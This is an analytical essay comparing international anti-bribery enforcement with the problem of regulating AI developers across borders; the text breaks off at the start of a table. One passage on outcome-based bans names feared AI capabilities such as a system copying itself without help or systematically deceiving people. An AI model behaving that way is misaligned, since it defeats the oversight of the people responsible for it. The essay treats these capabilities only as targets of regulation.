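# Reaching AI developers across borders: lessons from international anti-bribery enforcement

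## Background: foreign bribery law and the problem it shares with AI rules

Foreign bribery means giving or offering something of value to another country's official to win or keep business. The United States made it a crime in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), and for the next twenty years practically no other country did the same. Since 1999, the Anti-Bribery Convention has required its members to outlaw foreign bribery too. The treaty was negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. A few governments, especially the United States, have used these laws to punish companies for bribery on other continents.

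Their experience is relevant to AI because governments that want to restrict dangerous AI development face a similar problem. A company may be able to do abroad what its home country prohibits, and a country that acts alone may only shift business to its rivals.

### Why the United States banned foreign bribery

The FCPA grew out of the Watergate scandal. In 1973 the special prosecutor's work led to charges against several corporations for illegal gifts to political campaigns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then investigated how the companies had hidden the money. Its staff found false accounts and secret "slush funds", some of which had gone to foreign officials.

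The SEC suspected that the practice was widespread and invited other companies to come forward. Its *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) sets out the terms. People with no part in the payments would investigate the previous five years, the board would declare an end to the practice, and the company would file a report. Taking part made the SEC less likely to take a company to court but did not give it immunity. By April 1976, 89 corporations had disclosed questionable payments at home or abroad. Brewster's *Enforcing the FCPA* (2017) reports that more than 400 eventually used the programme. The worst case was the aircraft maker Lockheed, which had paid over $100 million to officials abroad, including Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and Kakuei Tanaka, a prime minister of Japan. Meanwhile, a $250 million government loan was keeping Lockheed out of bankruptcy.

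Congress worried more about the Cold War than about business ethics. If American companies bribed foreign ministers, Soviet propaganda about capitalism would look true. Senator Frank Church, who led the hearings, told colleagues, "What concerns us here is a major issue of foreign policy". Legislators also objected, more narrowly, that a company with a secret bribery fund was lying to its shareholders. Congress addressed both concerns in the statute, which makes foreign bribery a crime and requires companies with securities on American markets to keep accurate records. It passed unanimously in December 1977, with a $1 million penalty for companies and possible jail for executives, as the SEC Historical Society recounts.

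### Twenty years of little enforcement

Prosecutors hardly used the law at first. Brewster counted 40 cases by the SEC and the Department of Justice between 1977 and 1996, and 428 in the following twenty years. Buell's *The Market for Global Anticorruption Enforcement* shows a similar increase, from 52 actions up to 2000, with never more than five in a year, to 379 from 2001 to 2015. Most early penalties were also small. General Electric paid $68.5 million in 1992 and Lockheed paid $25 million in 1994, but the next largest penalty of the period was $1.5 million.

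American exporters had complained from the start that they would lose contracts to foreign rivals who could still bribe. In a government survey published in 1981, more than 30 percent of the responding companies with foreign business said the anti-bribery rules had cost American firms sales abroad. These were opinions, and nobody had measured the losses. Congress kept the law anyway, while the Reagan and first Bush administrations gave the agencies few resources to enforce it. In Brewster's reading, weak enforcement was a strategy that kept exporters' costs low enough for the statute to survive, and prosecutors stepped up their work only once a treaty let them pursue foreign competitors just as vigorously.

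The timing fits that account fairly well, though not perfectly. Case numbers didn't jump until 2001, a delay Brewster attributes to the years that overseas investigations take. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting law that followed the Enron fraud, then gave prosecutors new tools, which makes the treaty's effect harder to isolate after that. Brewster's evidence for the surge in investigations also includes a report of at least 75 open at the Department of Justice, but that report dates from March 1997, nine months before governments signed the treaty. Officials may have acted because they expected an agreement, or they may have had other reasons too.

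Most other rich countries subsidised foreign bribery by letting companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. According to *Combating Corruption in International Business Transactions* (Celentani, Ganuza and Peydró, 2003), the reasoning was that a bribe could be a necessary expense of earning that income. Some embassies even helped companies work out whom to pay. Respectable opinion put little pressure on governments to stop. In the 1960s the political scientist Samuel Huntington had defended bribery as a way around rigid bureaucracies, and until 1996 the World Bank treated corruption as a political matter outside its business. Competition for exports also discouraged governments from changing the policy. OECD governments could not agree even on a non-binding recommendation to end the deduction until April 1996.

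### The collective action problem

Suppose companies from two countries compete for contracts in a third. Each government can punish its own companies for bribery or ignore it. The numbers in the table are illustrative and only rank the outcomes for each country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Country B enforces | Country B looks away |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A enforces** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
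| **Country A looks away** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If countries A and B both enforce, their companies compete on price and quality, nobody wastes money on bribes, and each country scores 3. But if B enforces, A does better by looking away (4 instead of 3), because its companies then win contracts with bribes. If B looks away, A again does better by looking away (2 instead of 1), because otherwise it loses contracts to B. The same holds for B, so both look away and score 2, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The FCPA committed the United States to enforcing while other countries looked away, which scores 1, but the government barely enforced the law and so returned to 2 in practice.

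Celentani and colleagues reach a similar result in a formal model with many countries. A company there can bribe an official to accept shoddy goods at the full price. Call the saving from shoddy work *G*, the bribe *b*, the chance of discovery *m* and the penalty *F*. The company's chance of corrupting the official is *b/B*, where a larger *B* means an official who is harder to corrupt. Its expected profit from bribery is then

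(b/B) × (G − b − mF)

and the bribe that maximises this is (*G* − *mF*)/2. The country where the bribery happens chooses *m*, by deciding how hard to look. But in the model only the company's home country can impose *F*. If the home country imposes nothing, the best bribe is *G*/2 however carefully the host country investigates. And the home country has no selfish reason to impose anything, since prosecution costs it money and the benefits go to foreigners. This holds even though the model leaves out what the home country gains when its companies win contracts. Adding that would make the temptation stronger.

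On this analysis, a treaty can help but is not guaranteed to. Several outcomes are stable, some with wide membership and little corruption, and others much worse. Requiring a minimum number of countries to join before the treaty takes effect can eliminate some of the bad outcomes, but if the minimum is too high, the only stable outcome left can be one in which nobody signs. Celentani and colleagues also assume that countries that sign can bind themselves to enforce the treaty, though they acknowledge that real governments may sign and then do nothing.

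### What the Anti-Bribery Convention did

American governments sought a treaty almost from the beginning. Talks at the United Nations in the 1970s failed over Cold War politics and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid regime should count as illicit. Trade negotiators refused to treat bribery as a trade issue. Prospects improved in the 1990s, when corruption scandals embarrassed several European governments and economists gathered evidence that bribery held back poor countries. Transparency International, a campaign group with roots in the World Bank, lobbied for an agreement, as did General Electric, which was already subject to the FCPA and wanted its competitors under the same rules. Britain, France and Germany at first resisted on economic grounds.

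Governments signed the Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999. Five of the ten largest OECD exporters, together accounting for at least 60 percent of the ten countries' combined exports, had to ratify it first. It now has 46 parties, made up of all 38 OECD members and eight other states.

The convention requires each party to pass and apply its own law. Denler (2022) outlines the main duties in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*. Each party must make it a crime to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign official for the sake of business, directly or through a go-between. It must also set accounting rules against hidden bribes, help other parties with evidence and extradition, and keep economic and political considerations from influencing its investigations and prosecutions. No international prosecutor or court enforces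 the convention. Instead, the parties review one another's laws and enforcement through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, and this peer pressure is the main sanction against a government that does nothing.

The weak point is enforcement. Brewster points out in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* that the duty to pass a law is precise, and anyone can check the statute book to see whether a government has done so. The duty to apply the law is vague about how much money and effort a government must spend. By the end of 2012, fifteen years after the signing, well over half of the parties had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery, which in the payoff table corresponds to promising to enforce and then not doing so.

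The regime worked as well as it did because American prosecutors stopped relying on other governments to punish their own companies. Brewster's *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes how they charged foreign companies as well as domestic ones. They could usually do so because the foreign company had securities on an American exchange. Most other governments let these cases proceed and often helped with evidence. A French company could therefore be punished even if France did nothing, and American exporters had less reason to complain about unfair competition. But this also made the system depend heavily on the United States continuing to enforce the law. In February 2025 President Trump suspended FCPA enforcement by executive order, and new guidelines followed in June.

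### Jurisdiction, enforcement and settlement

A state's jurisdiction is its legal authority over people and conduct. In bribery cases, it has two standard grounds. Under the territory principle, a state may apply its law to an offence committed wholly or partly on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it may apply its law to its own citizens and companies wherever they act. If an American company bribes a Brazilian official in Brazil, Brazil has jurisdiction by territory and the United States by nationality. The Convention encourages a broad reading of territory, so a slight link such as a bank transfer may be enough.

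Countries' claims to jurisdiction therefore overlap, and the Convention does not rank them. It requires only that parties with competing claims consult if one of them asks. International law also does not stop two countries from punishing the same bribe. For example, the American engineering company KBR and its former parent Halliburton paid $579 million to American authorities over bribes for a gas project in Nigeria. KBR then paid Nigeria another $35 million.

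A country can criminalize an act committed anywhere in the world, but its police normally cannot arrest a suspect, search an office or seize a bank account in another country without that country's consent. The power to do these things is called enforcement jurisdiction. Prosecutors who want evidence from abroad have to ask for it, usually through a formal process called mutual legal assistance. If they want a suspect, they have to request extradition or wait for the suspect to travel.

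Companies are easier to reach than people because a multinational usually has assets, customers or access to investors to lose in the prosecuting country. This is one reason most large bribery cases end without a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. ABB, a Swiss engineering group with shares on an American exchange, signed one in December 2022 over bribes of more than $37 million at South Africa's state electricity company. Other companies plead guilty, as the German conglomerate Siemens did in 2008. The drawback of these settlements is that judges seldom decide how far the law extends.

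### The same problem for AI

No regime like this exists for AI, so any comparison has to use a hypothetical example. Suppose that country A forbids a dangerous kind of AI training and country B allows it. A developer in A can stop or move the work to B. If it stops, a competitor in B may carry on. Either way, the training may still happen, and A loses the business, the researchers and perhaps a strategic advantage. A government that expects this may decide not to pass the rule, or may pass it and leave it unenforced, as happened with the FCPA. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) call the shift of misconduct to those whom a regime constrains less "leakage", and test for it in foreign bribery. AI developers so far face little binding law that could cause leakage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management is still voluntary, with a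 few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal duties.

A bribe in Nigeria mostly harms Nigerians, so governments elsewhere could easily ignore it. A dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere, including in the country that allowed its training, so each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own developers that was largely missing for bribery. But gaps in enforcement also matter more for AI. Anti-bribery enforcement can miss most bribes and still do some good, whereas a ban on dangerous training might fail because of a single developer in one permissive jurisdiction.

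Few authors have compared AI rules with foreign bribery law. Most writing on AI treaties takes arms control as its model, especially nuclear arms control, in which governments promise to limit their own weapons and inspectors check that they do. That model suits a government's own AI programme, but most frontier developers are private companies, and a government that has promised to restrain them still has to investigate and prosecute them. Brewster groups bribery with antitrust and intellectual property, where treaties oblige states to police private conduct that they control only indirectly. An AI treaty aimed at companies would belong in the same group. Published proposals for inspections are much more common than proposals to go after offenders directly, such as the fine-insured bounty, which would pay informers out of the fines.

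## Whether AI developers would move, and what they can move

In the example of countries A and B, a developer could simply take its dangerous training abroad. In practice, how easily it could do that depends on which parts of the company have to move. A company can change its legal seat, the country whose law governs its parent company, without moving any computers. It can copy a finished model to another continent in under an hour. But its data centres and most of its customers stay where they are.

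The table gives a rough picture for a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The times are illustrative estimates.

| Part | Main cost of moving | Rough time | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Lawyers, restructuring, possibly exit taxes | Months | Staff, computers, customers |
| Researchers | Visas, relocation pay, resignations | Months to a year or more | People who refuse to go |
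| Computing hardware | Renting capacity abroad or building it | Weeks to rent, usually over a year to build | Buildings, power connections, long contracts |
| Model weights | Almost nothing | Minutes to hours | The original copy, unless the developer deletes it |
| Customers | Lost sales, if the developer has to leave the market | Customers don't move | The whole market |
| Investors | Finding backers who accept the new structure | Months | Existing shareholders |

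### Legal seat and investors

Langdock, a Berlin start-up that gives its customers access to American AI, changed its legal seat in 2026. In June it became public that an American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of it, and by September a German company had replaced that parent. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) puts the cost in the millions and calls the move highly unusual.

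In *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*, the lawyer Steiger (2026) describes how a German shelf company (a ready-made company with no business of its own) became Langdock Holding SE and took over the American parent's shares in the German operating company. The operating company kept running the service as before. Langdock still relies mainly on American computing and AI infrastructure and names two American firms, General Catalyst and Y Combinator, as its main venture capital investors. It says founders and employees living in Europe hold 80 percent of the shares, but Steiger finds it unclear who really owns and controls the company.

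Codesphere, a German cloud software company, made the same kind of move with advice from the law firm YPOG. Most companies that move seem to go the other way. According to Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026), German start-ups commonly place themselves under an American parent company in early funding rounds, partly to attract American venture capital. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) describes Langdock's return as against the trend.

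Langdock moved into the EU, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, because it wants to become a large European cloud provider. The case is evidence that a small AI company can change its legal seat fairly quickly, but not that strict rules drive companies out.

Tax makes the same step harder for a large company. Germany, for example, taxes the transfer of a business abroad as if the business had been sold, so the bill depends on what the company is worth. Under a rule like that, a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could owe a very large sum if it moved.

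### Computing hardware and researchers

Developers train advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues) put the cost of the largest computing jobs at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Because data centres are expensive to build, many developers rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

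Because developers can rent computing power, their work can move more easily than data centres can. A developer in country A can rent computing power in a data centre in country B and send its training job there over the internet. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies check on their customers for regulators, but warn that this will only succeed if many countries take part, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

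The developer does need a country with enough suitable chips to spare, and few countries have them. Toma (2026) reports in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power and Europe has a small fraction. American companies also supply around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. Toma is a business consultant and the figures are second-hand, so they are best read as rough estimates. A developer that could not rent enough computing power would have to build its own, which requires land, electricity and chips, and American export rules limit which chips it could buy in some countries.

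In June 2026, American restrictions temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, disrupting businesses and governments across Europe. Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore getting Anthropic to expand its presence in Europe by promoting the EU's stable and predictable law. Toma doubts that this would have made Europe much safer. Anthropic could move its offices, staff and headquarters and still depend on American chips and cloud services, and a government that controls one critical input can put pressure on the whole company.

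This dependence would also make it hard for a developer to escape American rules by moving to Europe. It would be much less help to a government without chips or cloud companies of its own. If Austria banned a kind of training and a developer left for the United States, Austria would have little to withhold except access to its market.

Researchers are a weaker constraint on moving. A company can't order people to emigrate, and a rival that stays can hire those who refuse. But large developers already have research offices in several countries, and a developer that wants to avoid a ban on one kind of training only has to move the team that does that training.

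### Model weights and customers

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. They are a large file. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 27 minutes.

A government therefore has far more leverage before training than afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can send a copy abroad before a prosecutor gets a court order. The developer of an open-weight model has already published the weights, so it doesn't need to move them. Serving millions of users still takes large data centres, but a small group that wants to misuse a model needs much less computing power.

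Customers, however, give developers a reason to stay. A developer that moves its research abroad can escape a country's rules and keep selling there only if those rules cover research alone. If they also cover sales, the developer must give up the market to escape them, so losing access to a big market is a much stronger threat than losing access to a small one.

### Evidence from token sales

So far, sales of digital tokens offer better data on relocation than AI does. In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project raises money by selling tokens to the public over the internet. In July 2017 the SEC published a report concluding that the tokens of the DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities and therefore subject to American investor protection law. The report made no new law, but its reasoning covered many other tokens, so sellers could now expect enforcement. Europe had no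 comparable event that summer, and places such as Switzerland and Malta were offering guidance or friendly rules.

Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted the ICOs in eight world regions for every month from January 2014 to December 2021. They compared the change in Europe after the SEC's report with the change elsewhere. Their totals work out to these monthly averages:

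| | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.60 | 18.67 | +16.07 |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.49 | 2.68 | +2.19 |

The study's main result is the difference between the two changes, 13.88, or about 14 additional ICOs a month in Europe. Europe was not pulling away from other regions before July 2017, and the increase began right after the report. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same calculation for each of the other regions, the largest result was 4.4, for Asia. When they left out six places popular with crypto companies (Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar), the estimate fell to 5.66, so these six account for more than half of the effect.

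Fourteen a month probably overstates the shift, though. ICOs were booming everywhere, and Europe already had 43 percent of them, so it would have gained more ICOs than most regions from the boom alone. If European ICOs had grown at the same rate as those in the rest of the world, there would have been about 14.1 a month after the report. There were 18.7, between four and five more. Europe's share of the world total rose from 43 to 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues still find a statistically significant effect in models based on proportional growth, but the shift looks smaller.

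North America gained slightly relative to other regions, by about 1.3 ICOs a month, when it should have lost ground if sellers had fled the United States. American ICOs might have grown even faster without the SEC's report. But the study counts ICOs by region and does not follow individual sellers, so it can't show that anyone left. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the report caused the change. They cite an earlier study by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, which found that restrictions in one country were associated with short-run increases in ICOs elsewhere.

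The study also may not show whether people moved or only their companies' registrations, because it assigns each project to the country of its registered company when that is known. A founder who registered a company in Switzerland but kept working in San Francisco would count as European.

Even if relocation explains the whole shift, token sales are among the easiest businesses to move. A seller needed some software and a registered company, and could reach investors all over the world without a local bank or broker. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips and enough power to run them. The ICO figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast companies might change their legal seats, but not to how fast they could move training.

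### The comparison with offshore finance

In *Offshore*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) argues that AI companies could split their operations across borders as the very rich split their assets. For example, a trust in Liechtenstein may own a shell company in Jersey, which controls more companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a flat in Miami. Each country's authorities see only part of the arrangement. In Nussbaum's AI example, a company wants to sell election disinformation that its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a rented data centre in Brazil, using data from a country with weak privacy law. The profits go to Guernsey.

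In Nussbaum's view, owners can avoid strict rules even when their assets are large and easy to track. Owners of cargo ships, for example, register them in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict safety and labour rules. Doing the same with software should be easier.

A ship registered in Panama still has to enter other countries' ports, where those countries can inspect it. Similarly, an AI developer that wants customers in a strict country remains within that country's reach. Nussbaum's disinformation company is harder to catch because it needs only one customer and an existing model.

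Nussbaum accepted in 2023 that the most capable systems were expensive and mostly belonged to large companies with a lot to lose, but expected such systems to get smaller and spread. The comparison with offshore finance therefore fits the use of existing models better than the training of new frontier ones. It could fit training too if training came to need so little computing power that developers could hide it among ordinary computing jobs.

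### Does regulation drive developers away?

Companies and politicians often argue that strict AI rules will drive developers abroad or let a rival country win. In May 2023 Reuters, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days Altman said it had no plans to leave. Nussbaum notes that OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy that year over regulatory questions. That withdrew a product from a market but did not move the company to another country.

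A threat to leave is easy to make, and it can soften a rule even if the company would never go. In the United States, the argument is usually about competition with China. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that technical leads are too short to be worth the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that good regulation doesn't slow companies much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment flows toward regulated markets, and that deregulation makes every country less secure, because dangerous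 capabilities spread to everyone.

Only the second objection bears on relocation, and the evidence for it is weak. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But an environmental rule usually lets a company keep making its product at a higher cost, whereas a ban on a kind of training forces the developer to give up the work or take it elsewhere. The claim about investment is also hard to reconcile with Toma's figure that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times the EU's, although regulation is only one of many possible reasons for that gap.

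Abiri's point about short leads is stronger. If competitors catch up within months, deregulation gains a country little. But a ban on dangerous training would also gain little time, even if no developer moved, unless the competitors' governments adopted it too.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a contest in which governments and companies both act strategically. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to favour their national interests, and companies try to shape those rules. Both have to balance the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, against the risk of fragmentation, in which every country has its own requirements and companies struggle to work across borders.

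A hypothetical sequence illustrates how such a contest might run:

1. Country A bans a dangerous kind of training.
2. Country B allows it and offers cheap electricity to developers who come.
3. A developer in A can comply, lobby against the ban or move the project to B. Country B's offer makes its lobbying more convincing.
4. Country A can drop the ban, accept the loss, or close its market to models that developers trained in B.
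5. If A closes its market, the developer must decide whether B's permission is worth more than A's customers. Other countries may join A, and each one that does makes the move to B less attractive.

In the payoff table for bribery, only governments made choices. Here the developer can change what A does by making a credible threat at step 3, and A's best response depends on how many customers it has and how many allies it can find. Lancieri expects pressure for countries with similar interests to form clubs and agree on common rules, but also expects conflicting interests and high stakes to push countries toward isolation.

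### California's proposals

California is now the most interesting place to watch to see whether AI developers would move, because several leading developers are based there and the state government wants to regulate them much more strictly. The state already has a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws on independent auditing.

In November 2026 Newsom's government published recommendations that go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human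 input. These proposals are not yet law, but *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Newsom wants quick action on them.

Bills followed in December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limit every quarter.

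The cap looks more likely than the shutdown power to make developers move. A developer may never receive a shutdown order, whereas a cap would restrict research that it wants to do every day. If the final law doesn't count computing outside California, a developer could comply by running the same experiments in a data centre in Texas. A limit on the *share* of computing power used for self-improvement would also let a developer do more of it by buying more computers.

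It is unclear whether any developer would leave over these proposals. Leaving California would be much easier than leaving the United States, since researchers would need no visas and the company would keep its investors, its federal regulators and its access to American chips. Nussbaum points out that American states already compete this way, with Delaware attracting companies and South Dakota attracting trusts. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Such a federal law would remove most of the advantage of moving to another state.

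The wording of a law can also give a developer a reason to leave. One proposed ballot initiative, on file with the California Attorney General, covers a company only if its main frontier research site is in California or at least 100 people there work mainly on frontier AI. The Attorney General's official summary of the initiative's costs mentions fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California revenue. Under that definition, a developer could move its main laboratory to Nevada, keep 99 such employees in California and go on selling to Californians without being covered. A definition based on sales in California would cover the developer wherever its laboratory was.

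## Defining an offence that other countries will recognise

A law can cover a developer's work abroad and still be hard to enforce there. Prosecutors need foreign governments to hand over evidence and suspects, and those governments are more willing to help if they also treat the conduct as a crime. In bribery cases, the bribed official's country usually does, because nearly every country bans bribing its own officials. But training a dangerous AI model may be legal in the country where it happens, which would make that country's government less willing to help.

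### What prosecutors have to prove in a bribery case

The FCPA's best-known offence applies to issuers, which are companies with securities listed in the United States or with a duty to file reports with the SEC. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, prosecutors have to prove six things:

1. The defendant is an issuer, someone who works for one, or a shareholder acting on its behalf.
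2. The defendant used the mail or another means of interstate commerce, such as a bank transfer. Prosecutors can skip this step when an American company or citizen acts abroad.
3. The defendant offered, paid, promised or authorised money or anything else of value.
4. The recipient was a foreign official, party or candidate, or a go-between who the defendant knew would pass something on to one.
5. The defendant acted corruptly, to influence an official decision or gain some other improper advantage.
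6. The purpose was to win, keep or direct business.

Offering a bribe is an offence even if the official turns it down, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone suffered harm. They also don't have to show that the defendant was certain where the money would go. Being aware of a high probability that it would reach an official counts as knowing, unless the defendant actually believed it wouldn't. An executive who pays a minister's cousin a huge commission and deliberately avoids asking where the money will go can be guilty.

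The statute exempts payments that speed up routine work, such as issuing a visa or connecting a phone line, but not payments for a decision to award business. A company that is unsure about a planned deal can ask the Attorney General, who has 30 days to say whether the deal would break the law under current enforcement policy. If prosecutors later bring a case, a favourable answer creates a presumption that the company complied. AI developers would probably need a similar service, because technical rules leave even more room for doubt.

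### Punishing false records

The FCPA's accounting rules require issuers to keep accurate and reasonably detailed records of their transactions and maintain controls that stop employees from spending money without authorisation.

Suppose a company pays a consultant abroad $2 million and records the payment as market research, and the consultant gives most of the money to a minister. To prove bribery, prosecutors have to show where the money went and why, and the witnesses and bank records may all be in the minister's country. Proving that the record was false only requires showing that nobody did any market research, and the company's own files may be enough for that.

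The SEC can bring a civil case over false records without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A criminal case requires proof that someone knowingly falsified the records or got around the company's accounting controls. In 2008, the German parent company of the Siemens group pleaded guilty to accounting violations, not bribery.

These rules build on accounts that listed companies already have to keep for their investors. Developers have no comparable worldwide duty to keep accurate records of AI training, so lawmakers would have to create one before they could use this method.

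### Payments that local law allows

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), Congress added a defence in 1988 for payments that are lawful under the written laws and regulations of the official's country. The law firm Willkie notes that the defendant must prove this defence, and that showing the country has no law against the payment is generally not enough. In *United States v. Kozeny* (2008), a case about alleged bribes in Azerbaijan, a federal court held that a rule that only spares the payer from punishment is not enough either. The Department of Justice reads the defence narrowly, according to Financier Worldwide's *The FCPA's statutory defences and considerations for corporate compliance*. Few defendants could use the defence, because governments seldom pass laws that allow bribery of their officials.

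The same defence could ruin an AI law. Suppose that country A bans a dangerous kind of training and copies the defence into its statute. If country B has no AI law, a developer who does that training there is still guilty under A's law, because the lack of a prohibition doesn't count as permission. But B could attract developers by passing a short law that licenses the training, and every developer with a licence would then have a complete defence in A's courts.

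Country A should therefore leave the defence out, or accept another country's licence only if that country's safety rules are as strict as its own. The diplomatic drawback is that A would be punishing people for work that B's parliament had expressly approved, and B would probably call that interference.

### Dual criminality and extradition

Even without the defence, A has to get custody of the defendant. Under dual criminality, a state extradites a person only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Extradition treaties usually also require that the crime be punishable by at least a year in prison in each. Courts generally compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, so "corrupt payment" in one country can match "bribery" in another.

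Before the Anti-Bribery Convention, a country could outlaw bribery of its own officials but not of foreign ones, which gave it a reason to refuse a request about a bribe paid in a third country. The Convention addressed this by requiring each party to make foreign bribery a crime. It also requires a party to treat dual criminality as satisfied when another party asks it for extradition or evidence in a case the Convention covers.

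Suppose A charges an executive whose company trained a model in B that A forbids. While the executive stays in B, where the training was legal, B will almost certainly refuse to extradite. If the executive flies to country C, C will also refuse unless it has a similar ban. If C's ban covers only larger models, it may still refuse because this one was too small. Some extradition treaties also let a country refuse if its own law wouldn't cover the same conduct abroad.

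Dual criminality can also block access to evidence. Many countries require it before they will search a building for a foreign prosecutor, so prosecutors in country A might never obtain the logs from the data centre in country B.

An AI treaty could copy the Convention's solution, but it would bind only the countries that joined. If B had not joined, prosecutors would have to look for something else the developer did that B does treat as a crime. For example, lying to a cloud company in B about why it was renting the chips might be fraud in both countries. Prosecutors would have no such charge to bring against a developer that worked openly and paid its bills.

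### Defining the offence by outcome

Lawmakers could define an AI offence by the outcome they fear, by training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model), by the size of the developer, or by breach of duties to report, test and keep records. A hypothetical case helps to compare these options. Country A forbids training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and country B has no AI law. A developer wants a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴. It does half the training in A, sends the half-trained model to its subsidiary in B, and finishes there. Each half uses 9 × 10²³ calculations, just below A's threshold.

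An outcome-based law would forbid AI that could cause a catastrophe. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), an essay by a technology lawyer, objects that such a law could be enforced only when it was too late. If the law forbids whatever leads to human extinction, the offence can't be proved until everyone who could prosecute it is dead. The essay argues that the law should forbid the earlier steps that make a catastrophe possible, as export controls do when they penalise a company for supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the company intended.

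The essay's main model is nuclear arms control, with limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The essay overstates the legal force of these figures. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to decide how much missing material would matter, and the missile figures come from an informal arrangement on exports. But the figures show that governments can agree on something measurable.

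The essay suggests banning dangerous AI capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also prefer to limit capabilities, but point out that nobody can reliably predict them before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also object that if a bad test result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to run the test.

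The split run would not break an outcome-based law until the model did serious damage. Under a ban on capabilities, the run might become illegal once someone tested the finished model, but by then the model would already be in B.

### Defining the offence by training compute

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty, which no government has adopted, starts with the outcome it aims to prevent, superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also says that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming for superintelligence. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that aim, which would be the hardest part of the case because most developers would sincerely deny it.

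The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. It also bans using more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. Governments must report any run above 10²² calculations before it starts and hand over all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.

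Scher and colleagues chose compute because it is relatively easy to define and measure, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips. They estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft requires countries to monitor any larger group of chips.

Other proposals use very different numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including one by Bilge and one by Miotti and Wasil that would reserve large training runs for a joint international laboratory. The table compares them with the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

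| Calculations | Effect above this level | Source | Status |
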